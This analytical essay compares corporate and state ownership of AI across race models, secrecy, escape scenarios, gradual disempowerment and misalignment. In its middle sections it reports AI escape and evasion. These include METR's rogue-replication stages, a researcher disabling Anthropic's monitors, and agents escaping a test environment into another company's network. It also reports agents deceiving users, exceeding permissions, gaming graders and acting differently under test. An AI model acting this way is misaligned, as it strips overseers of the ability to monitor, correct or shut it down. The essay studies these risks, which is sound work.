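A state that waits is not protected from a rival's unsafe AGI, so the expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines and cancels out when the state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], the threshold for racing. Leading brings an expected gain only once *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)*π*], which Tan calls the survival threshold. The suicide region lies between the two thresholds.

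Suppose, using invented numbers, that the follower gets nothing, deployment costs 10, each side loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of safety is 80 per cent. The threshold for racing is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If AGI is worth 30, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each state would rather lead. Doubling the loss from disaster raises the survival threshold to 62.5 but leaves the threshold for racing at 12.5. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

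A state that believes its own AI is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it puts the chance that its rival's AI is safe at 70 per cent instead of 80, its threshold for racing in the example falls to zero. Tan's evidence for this motive comes from companies. In his reading, their chief executives justify racing by saying that rivals would be less careful. His evidence that racers cut back on safety also comes from a company, OpenAI, which disbanded a safety team in 2024. A government might behave the same way, but evidence about companies can't establish that.

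Tan proposes two remedies, and the first depends on who owns the AI. A regulator would require a large deposit before deployment and keep it if the system had no independent safety certificate. In the example, a deposit of 200 would make each side as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could afford a deposit on that scale for a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still help. A government could demand a deposit from a company, whereas no authority could demand one from the United States or China. States could adopt the second remedy, a treaty to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need to receive 40 per cent of it.

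Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. If both waited in the example, each would get zero, which is better than −6. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that each decide, before the race is under way, whether to develop AGI at a careful pace or to accelerate. Exactly one of them gets there first. If either accelerates, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to represent the added risk of catastrophe.

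The following payoffs are invented to fit their rules. The first country to reach AGI gets 100 and the other gets 20. A careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates.

| What the countries do | One country's payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Its payoff if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
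| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared cost is 30, a country does best by being careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, and by accelerating if it doesn't. Restraint is then stable, provided that each side can verify what the other is doing. The threshold between the two cases is a shared cost of 20. In general, it is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the prizes for first and second place and *x* is the careful country's chance of winning against one that accelerates.

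The size of the disaster matters in this model because two careful countries avoid the added risk altogether. It doesn't matter in Tan's model, since a state can't avoid that risk by waiting when its rival will deploy anyway. The models differ less in their mathematics than in whether they assume it is too late for both sides to hold back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion and gives a formula. When the other side pauses, building superintelligence is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from doom. An owner who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a joint pause once the chance of doom exceeds 10 per cent. For an owner who weighs them equally, the figure is 50 per cent. The essay applies the same reasoning to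 the United States and China as to Anthropic and OpenAI, although a government and a company could put very different values on *D*.

RAND has also modelled a race in which states can sabotage each other. In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do, and both end up poorer. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead that the threat of sabotage will keep states from racing.

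Repeated play makes the rivalry worse in Root's analysis but can ease it in the version by Abraham and colleagues, because a country that accelerates today may face a rival that accelerates from then on. This requires that AGI be unlikely in any one round and that countries gain more from steady progress than from racing before it arrives. As AGI gets closer, future punishment matters less and restraint is harder to maintain. Both studies find that a large enough shared risk can make cooperation possible.

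### When a country is more than one decision-maker

Abraham and colleagues state that they ignore the tactics of individual firms. They assume that each country sets its priorities and its companies follow, and they list private firms as a possible extension. Tan mentions private actors as a complication but argues that adding players wouldn't change the main result, because the shared loss would still cancel out.

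Adding companies to the RAND game could change its result. Suppose the shared cost to a country is 30, and its government would be careful if it trusted its rival. Now suppose each of its companies bears only a third of that cost but expects the same prizes. Each company then faces the column where the cost is 10, and accelerates. Two governments could sincerely agree to hold back and still fail, unless they could enforce the agreement on their companies.

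The simplification also leaves out differences between what a government knows and what its companies know. In the RAND game, both countries have the same information about the risks. A real government may know less about its own companies' models than the companies do, as in *AI 2027*, so it might promise restraint without realising that a company had already broken it. Elections can also weaken agreements, because a new president may not honour the last one's strategy, and a rival that expects this has less reason to trust an agreement.

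Treating a country as one decision-maker is more realistic for The Project than for today's industry, because a government that controlled every large data centre could choose a national pace. But the models treat the country as the winner without specifying who inside it benefits. They would count it as a national victory whether an elected government shared the gains or a general used the AI to take power. Such models can therefore represent the danger of losing to China, but not the danger of a coup at home.

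### What secrecy would do

Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that developing AGI in secret would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. Secrecy means fewer people can find mistakes. A small group inside the project would have to judge whether the AI was safe, under pressure to finish and without outside researchers to check the group's methods. Secrecy also makes it harder to restrain the project's leaders, because legislators, judges, journalists and voters can't object to the goals given to an AI they don't know exists.

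The two dangers in Kokotajlo's argument don't depend on who owns the project. Companies can be secretive too, as OpenBrain is, though a government has stronger means of keeping the secret because it can prosecute people who reveal classified work. A government could also offset part of the harm by giving independent scientists and a legislative committee access to the project and the power to criticise and stop it.

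Publishing a project's test results and the goals it trains its models to follow need not conflict with Aschenbrenner's case for security, because the project could still guard its weights. But this openness could become dangerous as AGI gets closer. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while AGI is far off, because each side can see that the other isn't close. Near the end, the same information could lead the side that is behind to deploy an unsafe system before it loses. Secrecy is also dangerous if states rely on the threat of sabotage to deter each other. A rival that can't see how far the project has advanced may attack too early, or may discover the project too late for a threat to stop it.

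## Scenarios in which no person or institution controls the AI

A company or government can lose control of an AI system and still legally own it. In some scenarios the AI escapes, and copies of it run on computers that its owner cannot reach or does not know about, so an order to stop has no effect on them. In others the AI stays on its owner's computers, but people gradually hand it so many decisions that they can no longer overrule it in practice. An order to stop then fails because nobody in charge understands the system well enough to give it, or because nobody can accept the consequences.

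### How an AI could escape

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat model called rogue replication in 2024. In a November 2025 evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR defined it as the ability to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need" to operate independently of humans. The scenario has five stages:

1. AI agents start running without anyone's authority, because they copied their own weights, a thief took the weights, or someone released them on purpose.
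2. The agents obtain money and computing power.
3. They use these to run more copies.
4. They survive attempts to find them and shut them down.
5. Their numbers or abilities grow until they can do serious harm.

METR gave this threat model a lower priority than some others in 2024. A good reason to do so is that agents that can only survive are a nuisance, and would need far more skill or many more computers to reach the last stage and threaten a whole society. By then, companies, armies and criminals would probably have equally capable AI and more computers to run it on.

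By November 2025, however, METR treated rogue replication as one of two key precursors to an AI takeover, along with AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster. METR thought takeover risk was probably low as long as models could do neither. It considered rogue replication very unlikely within six months if progress stayed on trend, because the agents would have to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to catch them. Agents at the time could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

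Grey and Segerie add that escaped agents could become harder to stop without anyone planning it. Copies that are better at hiding or earning money would outlast the rest and gradually make up the whole population.

### What METR found inside four companies

In early 2026, METR looked for early signs of this scenario at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used them. METR calls a group of agents a "rogue deployment" if it operates on its own and no human knows about it or has approved it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly could have started a very small one and had a motive for doing so. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against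 a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Most of the evidence about agents' motives comes from cases of cheating. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent might therefore start an unauthorised process to complete an assignment without planning to keep running after the assignment ends.

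When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which matter more for surviving a search than for starting a process.

METR also tested the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors could not read the researcher's notes, though, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. Current models would have more trouble evading the monitors than the researcher did, because they have to reason in words to do hard tasks and a monitor can read those words. Monitoring would be much less effective against a model that could plan without writing anything down.

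METR's reassuring findings depend on the owner investigating and treating a shutdown as urgent. A company that needed the agents for its next product might hesitate to shut them down, and so might a defence ministry using them in a war. A ministry could search its computers as thoroughly as a company could, but outsiders would have less reason to trust the result. METR based its findings on access that four companies chose to give, and a secret state project might give outsiders none.

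An incident at OpenAI falls between a rogue deployment and a full escape. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, recounts in *On the Loose* how agents exploited flaws in the company's internal testing environment, reached the internet and entered the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. No human knew about this or approved it. The agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort someone could have unplugged the machines. OpenAI kept title and custody, and could regain control once it knew what the agents were doing.

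Once no one has custody of an AI, even a government might be unable to regain control of it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on a cluster that nobody monitors. Authorities who recovered a stolen copy would find it extremely difficult to verify that there were no others. The paper cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures against an AI that spreads by itself, such as disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. A government would have to weigh the enormous harm either would do against a danger it might not be able to measure.

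The original owner of AI agents might still be answerable for them after they escape its control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. People can still trace the agents' actions to that organisation, but nobody oversees the agents and no authority can enforce a shutdown everywhere they run.

If a ministry had owned the AI, it might have escaped because a spy stole the weights, rather than because a company connected the model to the internet for its customers. The later stages would hardly change, because they depend on who owns the computers on which the AI could run. A single state that owned every large data centre could search them all. When thousands of companies in many countries rent out computing power, each sees only its own customers, and a hostile government could shelter the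 AI.

### Whether an escaped AI could pay its way

Escaped agents need computers, and somebody has to pay for them. Ball calls this the only limit on self-replication that is intrinsic to AI. He expects competition for simple online work to leave agents earning barely enough to keep running, so he expects many escaped agents to turn to crime.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) gives a precise criterion for whether markets would contain such agents. Suppose the software of a few machines in an economy changes slightly. The economy is "evolutionarily stable" if market forces then stop the altered machines from spreading.

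A simple calculation, separate from Szentes's model, shows what this would take. Let *R* be one copy's monthly income, *C* its monthly computing bill, *K* the cost of setting up another copy, and *d* the share of copies that defenders shut down each month. If the agents spend their whole surplus on new copies, their number grows each month by:

(*R* − *C*) ÷ *K* − *d*

The table uses invented figures and sets *K* at $10,000.

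| How the agents support themselves | Income per copy | Computing bill | Share shut down | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | $5,500 | $5,000 | 20% | −15% |
| Work that few rivals can do | $10,000 | $5,000 | 20% | +30% |
| Ordinary work on stolen computing, strong policing | $5,500 | $0 | 60% | −5% |
| Ordinary work on stolen computing, weak policing | $5,500 | $0 | 20% | +35% |

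The economic objection holds for ordinary work. Legal businesses can run similar models without the expense of hiding, so they push the price of the work down towards the cost of computing. Escaped agents then earn too little to replace the copies they lose. The objection fails if the agents can do something their competitors can't, or if they don't pay for their computers. In those cases, whether the agents survive depends on policing.

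A rich enough backer could also keep unprofitable agents running indefinitely by covering their losses, without being able to direct them or call them back. Ball has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release self-supporting agents deliberately.

An escaped AI might also sell its own weights. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice. When Alice escapes, Alpha has between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources. They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They say the employee would need 13 years to catch up even if the employee's fortune grew twice as fast as the fund. That is true only if the fortune doubles relative to the fund every year. At annual growth rates of 10 and 5 per cent,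 catching up would take about two centuries. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies and can sell them to a competitor.

Alice could do the same with its weights. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that a second seller halves the total profit, and that the buyer wins 10 to 50 per cent of the market. On those assumptions, the weights are worth $50 billion to $750 billion to the buyer, though Xu and Shulman put the upper figure at $1.5 trillion.

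One reader of the essay objected that a price war between two sellers can destroy much more than half of the profit. Another, Donald Hobson, rejected the comparison of resources altogether, because a poor but clever AI could sabotage a rich company or divert its money. Daniel Kokotajlo added that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work for it.

A sale would also give the AI an owner again. The buyer would have custody of the copy it bought and could retrain it, switch it off or resell it. If a similar model were free to download, few buyers would pay much for Alice. The need for money therefore makes a large population of escaped agents less likely, but it does little to prevent a small one with an unusual skill or a generous backer.

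### The production web and the well-behaved firm

In the production web scenario, automated companies use up the farmland, water and air that people need, without any AI having to escape. Andrew Critch described it in 2021, two years before he and Russell included it in *TASRA*. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several ways humanity could die out even though "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Critch calls a process agent-agnostic if its result hardly depends on who takes part. A company whose director refuses to automate loses customers to one that automates, so replacing reckless directors with careful ones changes little.

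Critics argue that a firm whose AI really serves its shareholders could automate everything, trade with other firms and produce as efficiently as they do. Its shareholders would then become very rich and could buy whatever they need, so it is unclear when competition would force the firm to harm them.

Suppose two automated firms start out equal and each earns 30 per cent a year on its capital. One pays a fifth of its profit to its shareholders, and the other reinvests everything. After 20 years the firm that pays its shareholders is 74 times its original size, but its share of the two firms' combined capital has fallen from half to 28 per cent. After a century its share is below 1 per cent.

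If land and clean water are plentiful, the critics are right, because the shareholders are far richer than before. If the two firms have to bid for the same farmland, the one that pays nobody will eventually outbid the other. But that firm also has shareholders, and Critch's story needs a reason why they never take any money out. They might own the firm without controlling it, like the shareholders in the corporations that Means studied, or they might be unable to understand what it is doing.

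The example of pollution strengthens Critch's case. A firm can serve its shareholders faithfully and still poison a river, because most of the people who drink from it own no shares. The production web scenario therefore requires competing owners, plus either AI that shareholders can't effectively supervise or harm to people who own no shares.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a broader account of the same kind of drift. They argue that firms, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A firm needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most citizens to obey the law willingly. The argument runs as follows:

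1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgement in most roles.
2. Institutions adopt it, and those that hold back fall behind.
3. They come to depend less on people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
4. People lose the ability to put pressure on institutions by withholding these things.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Rich automated firms influence governments, for example, and AI-made media influence what voters want.
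6. People eventually have too little power to reverse the process, and institutions stop meeting their needs.

A hypothetical tax system illustrates the fourth step. If wage earners supply 80 per cent of a government's revenue and a quarter of them go on strike, the government loses 20 per cent of its income. If AI companies supply nearly all the revenue and wage earners only 5 per cent, the same strike costs the government 1.25 per cent, so it can ignore the strikers even though they still have the right to strike.

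This scenario doesn't require an AI to plot against anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues say it doesn't require any single transformative advance. It also doesn't require the law to let an AI run a company, because directors can keep signing off on decisions that the AI now makes.

One objection is that citizens would notice and vote for a change. This is a serious objection, at least in democracies, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. The usual reply is that voters may not understand what is happening to them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux similarly asks how people would know that they had begun to lose their agency. But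 voters would know that they had lost their jobs, and they could demand a halt long before they understood the cause.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, common to these scenarios, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could bring down the governments and markets that pay for AI research. Defenders of these scenarios could reply that automated firms can sell to one another, and that a country that stopped developing AI would still face competitors that hadn't. This reply is weakest for the early years, when AI companies still need human customers.

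Another possible defence is to give everybody an AI that faithfully serves them. It could explain complicated policies, organise campaigns and warn its user about manipulation. It would do less for workers' bargaining power, because employers still wouldn't need their labour. People would need some other source of power, such as shares in the automated firms or a legal veto. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, comprehensive regulation, international coordination and major changes to society, and they want to moderate the growth of AI's influence in the meantime.

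### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control on purpose. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to accepting self-driving cars. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

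Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future.

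Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called giving AI the power to govern "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would accept limits on using AI to build more advanced AI, and might slow some deployments to give people time to adapt to job losses. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him on that. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two men's stated positions are close.

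Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone crossing the line that Amodei draws. Each step can be a task given to AI, such as processing a tax return or writing a program, and people lose bargaining power as AI takes on more of them. Slower deployment would address this more directly than a ban on government by AI, but a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. Amodei's line matters more for a deliberate handover of control to AI, which would require a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

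### Whether a bureaucracy would drift too

A government ministry could lose practical control of an AI system even with no competitors, private firm or profit motive involved. In a hypothetical case, a welfare ministry has an AI system decide appeals because the backlog is long and money is short. The system does well, and the ministry lets its caseworkers go. Ten years later, a new minister finds that the system treats one group of claimants badly. She has the legal power to switch it off, but no one left in the ministry can decide a case, and millions of payments would stop.

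The table applies owner substitution to the main steps of gradual disempowerment.

| Step | Competing firms | One state without serious rivals | Several rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions replace people with AI | Follows, because firms that refuse lose customers | Can follow, to save money or time | Follows, because states that refuse fall behind |
| They stop needing people's labour and taxes | Follows for labour; the government may come to depend on the firms' taxes | Follows if the state receives the AI's income directly | Follows, including for soldiers |
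| People lose their leverage | Partly; voters can still ask the government to restrain the firms | Follows unless courts and elections still bind the state | Follows unless courts and elections still bind each state |
| Nobody reverses the process | Follows unless a regulator acts for everyone | Requires a government that is unwilling or unable to stop | Follows unless the states reach an agreement |

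Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen whether companies or the state own the AI. Competition pushes institutions to adopt AI faster and makes it harder for any of them to turn back. A state without rivals could move slowly, keep enough trained staff to take over from the AI, and reverse a mistake on its own. But if it also owned the AI and took the income, it would need its citizens less than a government that taxed private firms and their workers. The outcome would depend heavily on whether elections and courts could still remove its leaders.

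The closest real cases may be governments funded mainly by oil. Many political scientists have argued that such governments are less accountable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them, although researchers still dispute how strong the effect is. Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil and has kept it since, but its government still needs Norwegians' work and taxes their wages.

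## Is misaligned AI equally dangerous whoever owns it?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would kill everyone no matter who built it. If they are right, moving AI from companies to a government would not reduce the danger from misalignment unless the government then declined to build superintelligence.

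### The case that ownership is irrelevant

The book's website answers people who want the "good guys" to win the race. The argument in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* runs as follows:

1. Modern training methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend.
2. People would normally need a lot of trial and error to solve a problem like this.
3. With superintelligence there is no room for error.
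4. Today's engineers don't understand AI nearly well enough to succeed without it.
5. The builder's good intentions therefore make no difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI engineers are in a worse position than the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, though they neglected them. Nobody could write such a manual for AI. They also write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

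Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave a related warning in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton see this method as a temporary fix. It rewards an AI for scoring well, which is different from wanting to help, and AI systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's further point that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator.

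The table applies owner substitution to the combined argument, with a government laboratory in place of a company.

| Premise | What it requires of the owner | With a government laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards high scores, and the AI learns to game them | Use of current training methods | Survives |
| The AI behaves differently when it notices a test | Reliance on tests | Survives |
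| Nobody knows how to give the AI the right aims | No private scientific breakthrough | Survives, since the laboratory would hire from the same small field |
| People can't correct the first serious failure | An AI strong enough to resist them | Survives |
| Someone builds such an AI before the methods improve | An owner who can't or won't wait | Depends on the owner |

The first four premises concern the technology, and only the fifth concerns a decision, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept can change. They argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (If Anyone Builds It) that a country that understood the danger would have no reason to rush and would want a treaty. On their view, an owner's beliefs can determine whether anyone builds superintelligence, but not what happens afterwards.

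According to a sympathetic *Book Review*, the book claims that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence under "anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques", a condition its title omits. The reviewer would add "probably" to the claim. It would not cover an owner who waited for a different technique.

Christiano's estimates are more consistent with the owner making a difference. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true figure is lower, because governments may slow development. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10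 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down. If the risk depends on how fast developers go, it can also depend on who owns the AI.

### How hard alignment is

Lawfare's review objects that the book's thesis rests on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Owners can differ most in what they do before that system is built, but how much those differences matter depends on how hard alignment is.

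Suppose one owner is willing to spend two months on extra safety work before building superintelligence, and another twelve (both figures are invented).

| Safety work needed | Hasty owner, two months | Patient owner, twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Safe | Safe |
| Six months | Disaster | Safe |
| Ten years | Disaster | Disaster |

Someone who thinks ten years, six months and one month equally likely would put the risk at 67 per cent with the hasty owner and 33 per cent with the patient one. Someone who gives them probabilities of 95, 4 and 1 per cent would put it at 99 and 95 per cent. These two people could agree about how companies and governments behave and still disagree about whether ownership matters.

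The evidence on how hard alignment is is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the idea that current methods always fail, although Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that good behaviour in a weak model is poor evidence about a superintelligent one. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the main safety problems could take years or decades to solve, in which case a racing project would solve only the easiest of them.

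Even in the ten-year case, the patient owner could avoid disaster by discovering that twelve months weren't enough and stopping. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under direct US government control, makes it the first priority to continuously assess whether the project is on track to solve alignment. An owner who does this and acts on the result is safer than one who only works slowly.

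### Haste, secrecy, expertise and willingness to stop

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The least cautious developer may therefore finish first, and one developer is enough to decide the outcome for everyone. A careful government doesn't help much if a reckless company overtakes it, and vice versa.

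Companies and governments can both end up rushing, as the economists' race models showed. The MIRI team rates the risk of losing control under a US national project as high because it expects the project to use AI to automate AI research, which could produce a misaligned system that fakes good behaviour convincingly. But the team also lists factors that might make a government project less inclined to race, including civilian advisers, public input, cautious leaders and bureaucracy.

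*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares large companies, national governments and a US-led partnership of allies and firms as possible AI developers. It favours the partnership partly because a clear lead over adversaries would leave less reason to hurry. A single state or company with the same lead would have the same advantage. The partnership would also have to keep its lead while several governments agreed on each decision.

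An owner's willingness to stop depends partly on how well its model is guarded. Christiano told Patel that weak security at leading companies makes slowing down risky. If a company finished a very powerful model and delayed using it for safety reasons, someone might steal the model or the methods for building it. He therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research. This strengthens the case for having the state guard the weights, because an owner who trusts their security can delay with less fear of theft.

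Companies and governments are harder to compare on expertise. A new government laboratory would probably employ many of the same researchers and inherit their methods, but different people could have the authority to overrule them. A minister may be less tempted by a product launch than a chief executive would be, but also less able to tell a serious warning sign from an ordinary software fault. Christiano thinks companies' own risk assessment isn't mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong, so a minister might not be much worse at spotting danger.

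Kokotajlo warned that secrecy could hide mistakes from outsiders. It could also make a misaligned AI harder to fight. Gibbs reports that Christiano warned an AI resisting shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the AI, a technology company or the government was causing the trouble. If the government owned the AI, people would have more reason to suspect the government, and the country would have no separate developer with the technical knowledge to confirm or dispute the official account.

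These differences matter more when humans lose control of AI slowly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that social conditions have less influence on a sudden AI takeover than on misuse, but are crucial if misaligned AI causes harm gradually. The owner's last useful decision may come before the training run if the takeover is sudden, whereas a gradual one gives the owner years to change course, and gives courts, customers and voters years to intervene if the owner answers to them.

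### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined whether the United States should merge its AI companies' efforts. They define a centralised project as one where only one organisation does pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The US government could centralise development by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader. They treat "Western" as almost equivalent to American because they don't expect plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China.

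A single project would have no Western competitor to race. The benefit could still be small, because teams inside it might compete with each other and because, even if there were several projects, regulation could slow them. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

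The effect on the race with China is less clear. Merging American AI projects would pool their computing power, which might increase the US lead and so let the United States go more slowly later. But the merger might prompt China to merge its own projects, steal American research or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. Even with a longer lead, pausing might be hard if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

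Centralising AI development in one project would help information security by leaving fewer systems to defend and making government protection easier to get. But the project would also be a more attractive target, perhaps before its defences were ready, and it could be very large. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of a national project with 1,000 employees replacing three companies with 100 each, which would give spies more people to approach. They think centralisation would do more to stop smaller actors from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

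Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, and it would work more closely with the government, since several projects would all have to deal with the same president. The government could build checks into the project's design, but officials could reverse them, while competition doesn't depend on anyone's continued good will in the same way.

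Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralising AGI development in one project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They stress how unsure they are, and think that how well either arrangement is run matters much more than whether there is one project or several. They also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. For example, the market could support two developers if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train.

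Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends on their estimate that an AI takeover is less than 10 per cent likely. Centralising might, for example, cut the risk of takeover by a fifth and add five percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad and the risk of takeover is 10 per cent, centralising would increase the overall risk, because it would remove two points and add five. If the risk of takeover is 50 per cent, as Christiano puts it, centralising would reduce the overall risk, because it would remove ten points and add five. The cut of a fifth is invented, and Davidson and Hadshar doubt that centralising would reduce the risk of takeover significantly.

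Readers challenged several parts of the analysis after Davidson and Hadshar posted a version of it to an online forum. One argued that each additional AGI project adds another chance of producing a bad AI, and that a single bad AI could be fatal because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. Davidson replied that a single responsible laboratory might protect everyone by solving alignment, proving that standard training produces dangerous AI, or showing competitors a safe and profitable way to work.

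The commenter gave these three achievements 75, 30 and 20 per cent chances of meaningfully changing the catastrophic risk, and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson said he would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The table extends that example, assuming that each project has a 40 per cent chance of building an aligned AI.

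| Number of projects | Risk if one aligned AI protects everyone | Risk if one misaligned AI is fatal | Risk if all projects succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 84% | 60% |
| 6 | 5% | Over 99% | 60% |

The middle columns assume that the projects' results are independent. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fault lies in methods that every developer shares. Their view is close to the last column, where adding or removing projects changes nothing. Davidson thought the good apple would win by a large margin for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design world-ending weapons.

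Another commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. In one reader's invented example, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. With three projects, the thief divides the effort and has a 33 per cent chance at each, but a 70 per cent chance of robbing at least one. The authors agreed that one project would probably be more secure, but said that several projects would only need to be secure enough. They expected that the government could give two to five projects very strong protection.

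A further objection was that the comparison should hold the AI's capability fixed. A model of a given ability is equally worth stealing whoever owns it, so better security at a single project should reduce theft. The authors replied that China would see centralising as a sign that Washington considered AGI decisive, and would try harder. They accepted that a project set up for safety would send a different signal, but thought a project set up to beat China was much more likely.

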